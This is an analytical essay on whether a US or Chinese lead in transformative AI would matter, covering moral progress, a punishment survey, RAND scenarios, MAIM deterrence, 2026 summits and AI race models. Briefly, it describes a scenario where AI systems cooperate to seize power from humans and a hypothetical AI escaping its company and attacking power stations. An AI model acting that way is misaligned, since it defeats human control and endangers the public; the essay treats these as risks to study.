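The essayist who expects people under an AI-equipped Communist Party to live fairly well makes a related argument for an American lead. In recent centuries, people have begun to give more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations. As far as the essayist can tell, most of these changes began in the West and reached authoritarian countries later, if at all. The best possible future probably requires further changes that would seem odd to almost everyone alive today. A society where many people can propose and criticise ideas is more likely to find such changes than one where a few party leaders have the final say.

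A pleasant but closed society might therefore miss most of what it could achieve. Suppose the best future requires correct answers to six moral questions, such as which digital minds can suffer and how many people there should be, and each wrong answer halves the future's value. A society that got four wrong would have about 6 per cent of the possible value, even if its citizens were rich, healthy and content. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be.

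The essayist blames China's system of government rather than its culture, because Taiwan has a similar cultural heritage and is much more liberal. Chinese philosophy also has a universalist tradition. One reader pointed out that more than 2,000 years before the English utilitarians, the Mohists judged actions by their consequences and argued for equal concern for everyone. Communist writers have sometimes presented Mohism as a forerunner of Marxism, which is a Western idea. A Chinese-led world would therefore have plenty of ideas to draw on for moral progress, but thinkers would still need permission to use them against the party's doctrines.

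Past moral progress in open societies is weaker evidence than it looks that they would treat digital workers well. Peasants, women and minorities could protest and go on strike, and open societies gave them more chances to do so. Chickens can't protest, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Factory farming developed after 1900 in countries with free speech and elections. A company could design digital workers that enjoyed servitude and never complained, and its customers might have no more reason to worry about them than they now do about chickens. Pluralism would still help, because somebody could object on the workers' behalf, but winning the argument would probably be harder than it was for people who could speak for themselves.

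Western societies have also done great harm in the name of universal values. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which Western governments encouraged and supported with intelligence. A co-author replied that the West had betrayed liberal principles there rather than followed them. That seems right, but a country that leads in AI might not follow its principles either.

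### What did the punishment survey find?

Another reader objected that the West has produced some of the best moral ideas but also some of the worst, including the belief that certain people deserve to suffer forever. Careful thinkers have held this belief. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, who wrote that the blessed in heaven would rejoice at the punishment of the wicked, and the American preacher Jonathan Edwards, who thought the sight of hell would make the saints happier forever. If people with this belief controlled advanced AI, they might try to build a hell.

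*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey designed partly to test how common support for eternal punishment is. It questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, kept the answers of 1,084, and found more support in China than in the United States. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell did not exist, "we should create it" to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The other two concerned a system that would make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.

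Participants counted as consistent supporters if they agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. About 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese participants and 10 to 14 per cent of Americans met these criteria, depending on the statement. For the statement about creating hell, the share was 11 to 14 per cent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Religion alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Pakistan is mostly Muslim and most people in China are atheist or agnostic.

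Among the Chinese participants who passed the checks for careless or dishonest answers, a quarter said that at least 10 per cent of humanity deserved eternal pain. A sceptical reader had noticed a supplementary table in which that figure seemed to be 58 per cent. A researcher explained that the table covered nearly everyone who took part, including people who had failed attention checks, given impossible birth years or admitted answering dishonestly. The reader replied that such a large difference suggested Chinese participants had been less careful on average, so their remaining answers might still be less reliable.

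Random clicking is unlikely to explain the result. Someone answering at random would agree with a statement three times in seven and choose "Forever", the last of 11 options, once in 11, so they would count as a consistent supporter only about 4 per cent of the time. Random answers should have lowered the Chinese figure. The researchers also found that removing all the attention checks barely changed the share of consistent supporters. But someone who rushed through the survey by always choosing the highest option would count as a consistent supporter every time. Translation may also have changed the meaning of the questions.

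The Chinese and American figures differ by about five percentage points, which is small for a survey of this size. If about 180 of the remaining participants came from each country, the margin of error on a comparison between two countries would be around seven points. The participants were also internet users rather than a representative sample of either population.

In a democracy, the 10 to 14 per cent who supported creating hell would have to persuade many other people before they could build it, whereas a sole ruler who shared their view could act on it alone. Support for creating hell was also modestly correlated with sadism and with several measures of fanaticism, and people with those traits may be more likely than most to seize power. The survey is therefore better evidence for avoiding one-person rule in any country than for preferring Americans to Chinese.

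### How does the gap look under different ethical views?

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much the leading country matters. Suppose, for illustration, that values lock in early and that a surviving world has one of three futures. An American lead gives a 20 per cent chance of an excellent future, 78 per cent of a pleasant but limited one and 2 per cent of a terrible one. The figures for a Chinese lead are 5, 92 and 3 per cent. In the last column, the chance of a terrible future under an American lead is 5 per cent instead of 2, and the chance of a pleasant one falls to 75 per cent.

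| Ethical view | Value of excellent, pleasant and terrible futures | US | China | Gap | Gap if the US risk of a terrible future is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts total welfare | 1, 0.1, −1 | 0.26 | 0.11 | +0.15 | +0.11 |
| Gives priority to preventing extreme suffering | 1, 0.1, −10 | 0.08 | −0.16 | +0.24 | −0.07 |
| Also values self-government for its own sake | As for total welfare, plus 0.3 if people can remove their rulers | 0.44 | 0.14 | +0.30 | +0.26 |

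For someone who counts total welfare, more than 90% of the gap arises because an excellent future is more likely if the United States leads. The rest is small because, to them, a pleasant life under the Communist Party counts for as much as a pleasant life anywhere else. Their preference therefore depends mainly on whether pluralism leads to moral progress.

Someone who gives priority to preventing extreme suffering cares most about the rarest outcomes, so three percentage points are enough to reverse the preference. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus thinks most people in China are probably doing fairly well, apart from groups such as political prisoners and the Uyghurs. He worries that a totalitarian or fanatical regime could control a small part of the universe and cause enormous suffering there indefinitely, and he puts the chance of this at perhaps more than 1 per cent. *Convergence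 and Compromise* adds that a ruler who didn't care about suffering could threaten to create more of it to extort concessions from people who did care.

History gives some reason to prefer democracies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that totalitarian regimes caused 60 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800, other authoritarian regimes 30 per cent and democracies less than 3 per cent. But these figures exclude animals, and democracies farm billions of them in terrible conditions. An American-led future that took factory farming to other planets could contain more suffering than a Chinese-led one that replaced it with lab-grown meat. There is little evidence about which country would be more likely to do either.

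People who value self-government for its own sake have the strongest and most stable preference in the table for an American lead. They would object to Communist Party rule even if it made people richer or happier, or if people were designed to love the party. But their preference assumes that Americans could still remove their rulers. An American government that used AI to enforce its own idea of liberty forever would also deny self-government to everyone born later, unless it let them change the rules.

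## What happens if no single country dominates?

In a multipolar outcome, no government can impose its values on all the others, so it matters less which of them developed transformative AI first. But the size of the first country's lead affects how likely this outcome is and how dangerous the years before it are.

If the lead is only a few weeks, nobody has time to fix a safety problem, and each side may be unsure who is ahead. A lead of several years allows more caution, but the leader may use the time to make its position permanent, and the trailing country may attack to prevent that. The table below uses invented probabilities, which are the same whichever country leads. Catastrophe (including a devastating war) has a value of 0, shared power 0.9, American domination 0.7 and Chinese domination 0.5.

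| Lead | Catastrophe | Shared power | Leader dominates | Value if the US leads | Value if China leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 75% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 9 months | 12% | 63% | 25% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 3 years | 14% | 20% | 66% | 0.64 | 0.51 |

With these numbers, an American lead is best at the middle length and a Chinese lead is best at the shortest. Which country leads matters more as the lead grows, because more depends on what the winner does with its power.

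The United States would also probably find it easier than China to turn a nine-month lead into domination, because it has rich allies and a larger stock of chips. If a nine-month Chinese lead had only a 10 per cent chance of ending in domination and a 78 per cent chance of ending in shared power, it would be worth 0.75, slightly more than the American one. Anyone who wants power to stay shared therefore has to consider both how able each country is to dominate and how it would behave if it did.

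A short lead doesn't guarantee a balance of power. In RAND's simulation, the length of the lead barely affected how often the gap closed.

### RAND's eight scenarios

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, covers the effects on world order more broadly. Its eight scenarios draw on existing research and 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and differ in how centralised AGI development is and who gains from it. The table gives each scenario's title and main events.

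| Result | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The US gains | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** the US and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals the chips for it | **The New '90s:** Washington controls AGI directly, and rivals are more than a year behind |
| US adversaries gain | **Cold War 2:** the US and China reach rough parity and compete for influence | **Authoritarian Advantage:** China uses AGI more widely and sells surveillance abroad |
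| Both lose | **The Wild Frontier:** AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and small groups all have it | **The AGI Coup:** AI systems cooperate to take power from humans |
| Development halts | **The Corked Bottle:** an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers secretly evade | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China fears falling behind for good and risks a war |

The identity of the leading country clearly matters in three of the eight scenarios by Pavel and colleagues: the coalition of democracies, The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage. It hardly matters in The Wild Frontier, The Corked Bottle or The AGI Coup, and in Cold War 2 neither the United States nor China is far ahead. In the war scenario, China attacks because the United States leads, but Pavel and colleagues say any powerful state might do the same if it feared becoming permanently weaker. They chose the scenarios for their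 impact rather than their probability, so these counts don't show how likely it is that the leader's identity will matter.

The American and Chinese victories have different causes. In The New '90s, the United States wins because it has more chips, protects its models from theft and manages to control them. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI suits dictators, partly because a loyal AI would tell them what their officials hide, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. China's strength in this scenario comes from using AGI widely rather than from inventing it first.

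The scenarios measure national power from an American point of view, so they are an awkward guide to what would be best for the world as a whole. Parity in Cold War 2 counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States started out ahead, but a Brazilian might prefer parity to domination by either country. The researchers also considered an outcome in which the United States and China both gain power over everyone else, but included it in the first two rows. That outcome may be the most important one for the 79 per cent of people who live in neither country. The subject is also fairly new. CNAS, a Washington think tank, noted in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that analysts have studied AGI's effect on American and Chinese competition less rigorously than the technology itself.

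### Is shared power better?

The main argument for shared power is that it protects people against tyranny. Suppose there are two powers of equal size, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny. If one of them dominates the world, there is a 30 per cent chance that everybody lives under tyranny. If they share power, that chance falls to 9 per cent, but the chance that at least some people live under tyranny rises from 30 to 51 per cent. On average, 30 per cent of people live under tyranny in both cases.

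Sharing power is therefore better only if the free half of the world helps people in the other half, for example by taking in refugees or by showing them that they could live differently. By the standards of someone who cares most about preventing extreme suffering, sharing power may be worse. Forethought argues that having many independent decision-makers makes it more likely that somebody holds the right values, but for the same reason it is also more likely that somebody holds the worst ones.

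Shared power also leaves room for different ways of life and lets countries bargain over what they care about most. One country might give up its claim to distant planets if the others agreed never to create digital minds that suffer. Such a deal would need enforcement, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help by monitoring arms control agreements and enabling countries to make binding commitments. However, countries could also bind themselves to carry out threats.

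The biggest drawback of a balance of power is the risk of war, because the balance has to hold every year. If the risk of a devastating war is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of one within a century is 39 per cent. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent would require an annual risk of about 0.05 per cent. A single dominant state might face rebellions, but it would have no rival of equal strength.

Competition may also weaken safety standards. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. James Fearon, who doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power conquer another, worries more that small groups could use it to make biological or chemical weapons. That danger grows with the number of people who have access to the strongest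 models.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) compare several arrangements for governing AI. MIRI thinks that AI is likely to cause human extinction unless countries change course. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and bad lock-in as high if the US government races to control AI worldwide, and as medium if power is shared among private companies that keep competing much as they do now. They rate loss of control, the danger they fear most, as high in both cases. These ratings are their judgements, not forecasts from a model.

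### Why is joint restraint so difficult?

Countries that share power could agree to slow down. Root's game theory model suggests that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could make such cooperation possible. An invented example shows why the size of the danger matters. Two countries can each race or hold back:

- If both hold back, each gets 0.8.
- If only one races, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.2, unless the race ends in catastrophe, in which case both get 0.
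- If both race, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.2, again unless there is a catastrophe.

If any race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 0.9, so each country has a reason to break an agreement not to race. If the risk is 25 per cent, racing alone is worth 0.75, and both countries do better by keeping the agreement. But a country that holds back while the other races gets only 0.15, compared with 0.45 if it races too. So even two governments frightened enough to stop will keep racing if neither can check what the other is doing.

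It is hard to check whether countries are complying with an agreement to limit AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI is in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses look so similar. Inspectors can count missiles without learning much else, but to find out whether a data centre is being used to design medicines or weapons, they might have to see a country's commercial and military secrets.

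Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and profitable markets. This could make some weapons easier to monitor, but it would do little about self-accelerating research, which could happen entirely in civilian data centres.

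### Why might a trailing country attack?

A country that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight now. The leader could promise not to abuse its future power, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once nobody could enforce it. An attack makes sense to the trailing country if

(P₀ − P₁) × L > C

where P₀ is the chance that the leader will dominate if nobody intervenes, P₁ is the chance after an attack, L is how much the trailing country would lose from being dominated, and C is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation.

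Suppose the trailing country would lose 100 if the leading country dominated, 5 by attempting sabotage and 60 by going to war. If the leading country has a 30 per cent chance of dominating, sabotage that halved this chance would be worth 15, so the trailing country would attempt it. A war that cut the chance to 5 per cent would be worth only 25, which is less than the 60 it would lose by fighting. Now suppose the leading country is further ahead and its data centres are so secure that sabotage would reduce its chance of dominating only from 80 to 78 per cent. Sabotage would then be worth only 2, which is less than the loss of 5, but a war that reduced the chance to 10 per cent would be worth 70. Better security can therefore make war more tempting by removing the milder option. If a war were likely to turn nuclear, the loss from fighting could easily exceed 100, and only a government that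 badly misjudged the danger would start one.

Rival countries might well misjudge their relative strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its weapons. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AGI can do. Even if an AI-guided first strike would fail, a government that feared one might attack first.

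Some evidence from simulation exercises suggests that beliefs about AGI matter in this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted the US government to respond more aggressively, even though that would mean bypassing its usual procedures. Real officials might be more careful than the participants were, but they might also have less time.

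The experts disagree about whether a faster race would make war less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a quick and transparent race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous in itself. Kreps's argument seems to depend more on transparency than on speed, and racing countries have little reason to show each other their progress.

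### Could mutual sabotage keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each country would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce a superintelligence, so that no country would try to build one alone.

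*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, suggests treating fully autonomous AI research as a red line. Countries would spy on each other's projects and sabotage worrying ones with increasing severity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also see promise in deterrence, describe an escalation from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally physical strikes. The threat is realistic for now because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and most AI companies have weak security. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threats would eventually persuade countries to accept inspections.

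The most serious objection may be that the threat doesn't deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Let G be the gain from succeeding, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, and K the extra cost of trying and failing. Racing is better than stopping if

(1 − s) × G > s × K

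If a country loses nothing when its project is sabotaged, racing is better than not racing unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, the loss has to be more than a ninth of the gain from winning to make racing the worse choice. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racing country would face growing reprisals and have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. Those losses might outweigh a modest gain, but if winning means world domination, even a ninth of the gain is very large. They also say that sabotage would be useful even if it only slowed a determined country down, which seems right.

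Other critics doubt that countries would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the plan assumes. Satellite photos of a data centre can't show whether the AI inside has taken over its makers' research. David Abecassis thinks the final acceleration might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years, which would leave time to respond.

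Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists features of nuclear deterrence that AI lacks, including clear red lines and a reliable way to identify and punish an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by disabling a project, so it doesn't require retaliation or even knowledge of who was responsible. But a country that doesn't know who attacked it might retaliate against the wrong one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees that rivals would be tempted to sabotage each other, but doubts that their threats would be credible. An American or Chinese leader would have to be very determined to bomb a data centre in the other country.

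Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that many of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM, since intelligence agencies can spy on rivals' data centres without a published doctrine. But this doesn't show that MAIM would make the race safer. Barnett and Scher think that if states threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects, the risk of losing control would fall but the risk of war would be high. They also point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to breach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if security became too strong for that, states could threaten each other's projects only with missiles.

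If mutual sabotage worked, it would matter less which country was ahead, because each could stop the other from developing transformative AI. Sabotage would favour whichever country was better at spying and could rebuild its data centres faster.

Some researchers would rather not rely on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a RAND newsletter, favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that, whoever is ahead, the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. These preparations could reassure Americans that their country would survive losing the lead, but China might see them as a threat.

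### Could anyone else lead?

A coalition of democracies would be less likely than one country to turn into a dictatorship. Suppose five governments control the AI by majority vote, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming autocratic. The chance that a majority do is about 6 per cent. If we value an accountable leader at 0.9 and a dictatorship at 0.4, the coalition scores 0.07 higher than one such government. But a stronger bloc might frighten China more, and raising the risk of war by about eight percentage points would cancel the benefit.

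Part of this coalition already exists. The United States can't control the supply of advanced chips alone, and Pavel and colleagues treat its cooperation with Japan and South Korea on export controls as a model. Real joint control looks much less likely. Most of the chips are in the United States, so an American president could stop sharing and leave the other members without AI of the same quality. Democratic decline also tends to spread across borders, so the five risks wouldn't be independent.

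**An international consortium** that included China would change the valuation more. It scored 0.98 in the 2024 simulation, well above an American win in a race. But it would have to be the only advanced project in the world. If the United States and China joined but kept their own projects, the consortium would be another competitor. And if one faction captured that sole project, nobody outside it would be strong enough to resist.

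Such a project doesn't look feasible soon. In RAND's Corked Bottle scenario, even an AI accident that damages critical infrastructure leads only to a treaty that both powers evade. Barnett and Scher propose a more modest first step, an "off switch". It would consist of the laws, institutions and technical means to monitor AI development everywhere and halt it if governments later decide to. Countries that disagree about the danger could still agree to build one. But the same tools would give whoever controlled them a lot of power, and Barnett and Scher still rate the risk of bad lock-in as medium.

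Middle powers can't build the best AI, but some could withhold what others need to build it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Threatening to withhold supplies would be most useful for making both superpowers accept safety rules or share AI's benefits.

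But the veto wouldn't affect both superpowers equally. China already has trouble buying this equipment, so a new embargo would mostly slow the United States and shorten its lead. Existing chips would also keep working, and Taiwan and the Netherlands are unlikely to defy Washington because they rely on American military protection. A joint threat by several suppliers would be more credible than a threat by one, but they would have to make it before either superpower could manufacture everything itself.

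### The diplomacy of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held three summits in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, as Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the leaders agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which explains the odd wording in the recent American chip rule.

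The third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced friendlier language but less that anyone could verify. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into what it meant. The American rule on overseas data centres took effect the same day. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the disputes over AI chips and export controls.

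The day after the summit, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). An outsider would struggle to tell whether an officer had considered an AI's recommendation or just approved it. The understanding also places no limit on AI research, so it doesn't affect which country gets ahead.

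If an AI escaped from a Chinese company and broke into American power stations, Washington might think Beijing had ordered an attack. A quick, believable warning through the safety channel could prevent a war, whichever country was leading in AI. But the channel works only if officials use it, and either government would find it embarrassing to admit that a national champion had lost control of its AI.

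Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham hopes for a deal in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. So far the compact is only a British proposal, and Britain has no dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament.

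Governments might readily sign the compact's central principle but find it hard to keep. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A government could promise in good faith to keep control of its AI and still lose it. The parts on incidents and independent checks would do more to improve the survival term, because they could reveal a problem before it became a catastrophe.

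Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to take part. Britain can't force either to, but it could offer both countries its institute's expertise in testing frontier models. China may hesitate to accept, since the institute has worked with its American counterpart to assess a Chinese model's hacking skills.

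## Does preferring one country justify racing to be first?

A person can be confident that an American lead would be better than a Chinese one and still oppose a race, because racing changes the risk of catastrophe as well as each country's chance of winning. Even a fairly small increase in risk can cancel the benefit of a better winner.

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 85 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe whichever country is first. As in the 2024 simulation, a surviving world is worth 0.95 if the United States leads and 0.80 if China does. Without a race, each country is equally likely to be first, so a surviving world is worth 0.875 on average and the expected value of the future is 0.85 × 0.875, or 0.744. If a race raised the United States' chance of being first to 80 per cent, a surviving world would be worth 0.92 on average, and the expected value of the future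 would remain 0.744 if the chance of survival fell to 80.8 per cent. The race would therefore do more good than harm only if it added less than about 4 percentage points of catastrophe risk.

In general,

Break-even added risk = S × (1 − W₀ / W₁)

where S is the chance of survival without a race, and W₀ and W₁ are the average values of a surviving world without and with one. The table keeps the American value at 0.95 and varies the Chinese one. Its last column uses the smaller change in the odds that came from lengthening the American lead from four months to nine.

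| Value of a Chinese-led future | Gap between countries | Break-even if the US chance rises from 50 to 80% | Break-even if it rises from 63 to 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 4.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 10.1 points | 4.8 points |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 16.7 points | 7.9 points |
| 0 | 0.95 | 31.9 points | 15.5 points |

People who think a Chinese-led future would be as bad as extinction can accept a lot of extra risk of catastrophe from racing, though not an unlimited amount. Those who see only a modest difference between the countries should reject a race that makes catastrophe even slightly more likely.

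Two other assumptions matter about as much as the gap. If the United States is also safer, with a 90 per cent chance of survival against China's 80, the break-even in the main example rises from 4 points to 7. But racing might make an American victory less valuable, for example by concentrating power in a secret project. If it cut the value of an American-led future from 0.95 to 0.90, the break-even would fall to half a point.

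### Why would anyone cut safety?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known explanation of why a race might add risk even though a catastrophe would hurt the winner too. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

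A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e. But one of n identical teams would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more likely by ε to end in disaster. The gain equals the loss when

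s = μ / (e × n)

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Two bitter enemies with μ = 1 would therefore choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives an even chance of disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capabilities | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
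|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk falls when skill matters more than cutting corners and when teams dislike each other less. Extra teams usually increase the risk and, surprisingly, so does information. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut back on safety, a gamble it might not think worthwhile if it knew nothing.

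Enmity in this model is equivalent to a preference for one country's victory. If a Chinese win is worth 0.80 and an American win 0.95, the enmity is about 0.16. If both countries had that much enmity towards each other, μ was 1 and all capabilities were public, the risk of disaster would be 15 per cent. If each thought the other's victory as bad as a disaster, the risk would be 67 per cent. A government that exaggerates how bad its rival's victory would be therefore makes the race more dangerous, even if it is right about which victory would be better.

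These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the real value of μ. The teams also choose their safety level only once and can't respond to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when people played a similar game, those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to what their opponents had just done. If governments behave the same way, a longer American lead might make American developers more careful and Chinese ones less so.

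### When do rivals hold back?

In newer models, competitors can watch and respond to each other, which sometimes makes restraint possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the better of the two firms' AIs is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

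If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they pace themselves, and the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels, either behaviour can sustain itself, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

In a simple case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two evenly matched firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both went at full speed, and safety knowledge improves at half that speed. The firms then do better by pacing together than by racing together if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 5 per cent a year. Each firm still has to resist pulling ahead while the other waits. The firms care only about their own profits, so they would hold back at a lower risk if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

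Their conclusion about information is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues'. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. The two results are compatible because knowing a rival's position helps teams that are trying to keep an agreement, but is dangerous if they can only use it to decide how much to skimp on safety.

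Public warnings present a similar problem, because a developer that announces a danger also reveals its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) finds that voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of accidents, even though they spur rivals on. If advanced developers could report dangers confidentially, their warnings would spur rivals on less.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which competitors race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. If everyone suffers the same disaster whoever causes it, the disaster doesn't affect anyone's choice. This is right if one country's restraint wouldn't make a disaster less likely, which is a strong assumption. With the earlier values of 0.95 and 0.80, a two-way race is worth 0.70 if it carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and each country has an even chance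 of winning. If China races whatever the United States does, staying out is worth only 0.64 to the United States when the risk remains 20 per cent, but it is better than racing if it lowers the risk below 12.5 per cent.

The size of the lead also matters. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing and none from pausing. Under these assumptions, racing is most tempting when the two countries are nearly level. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps going in the hope of overtaking it. Both pause if they think losing control would be much worse than losing the race. The outcome depends on how bad each government believes a loss of control would be, so persuading officials of the danger could change it even if the technology stayed the same.

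### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think a race is inevitable usually see it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes it this way and argues that governments care more about relative power than about safety, because a rival's advantage is an immediate threat while misaligned AI is a future one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this view and change the payoffs in three steps. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other country's are the same.

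| Assumption | Both hold back | This country races alone | Both race | This country holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than its advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is also less likely to bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also has large benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the last row, holding back is better for a country that expects its rival to hold back too. The last row is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

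Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being dominant in the third row, where racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. But racing there still never does worse than restraint, so a country with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back would race. Restraint becomes attractive only in the last step, when the benefits of cooperation raise the payoff of mutual restraint to 5. Even then, taken literally, the numbers make holding back the better choice only if the rival has at least a one-in-three chance of holding back too. The researchers mean the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so this threshold isn't an estimate.

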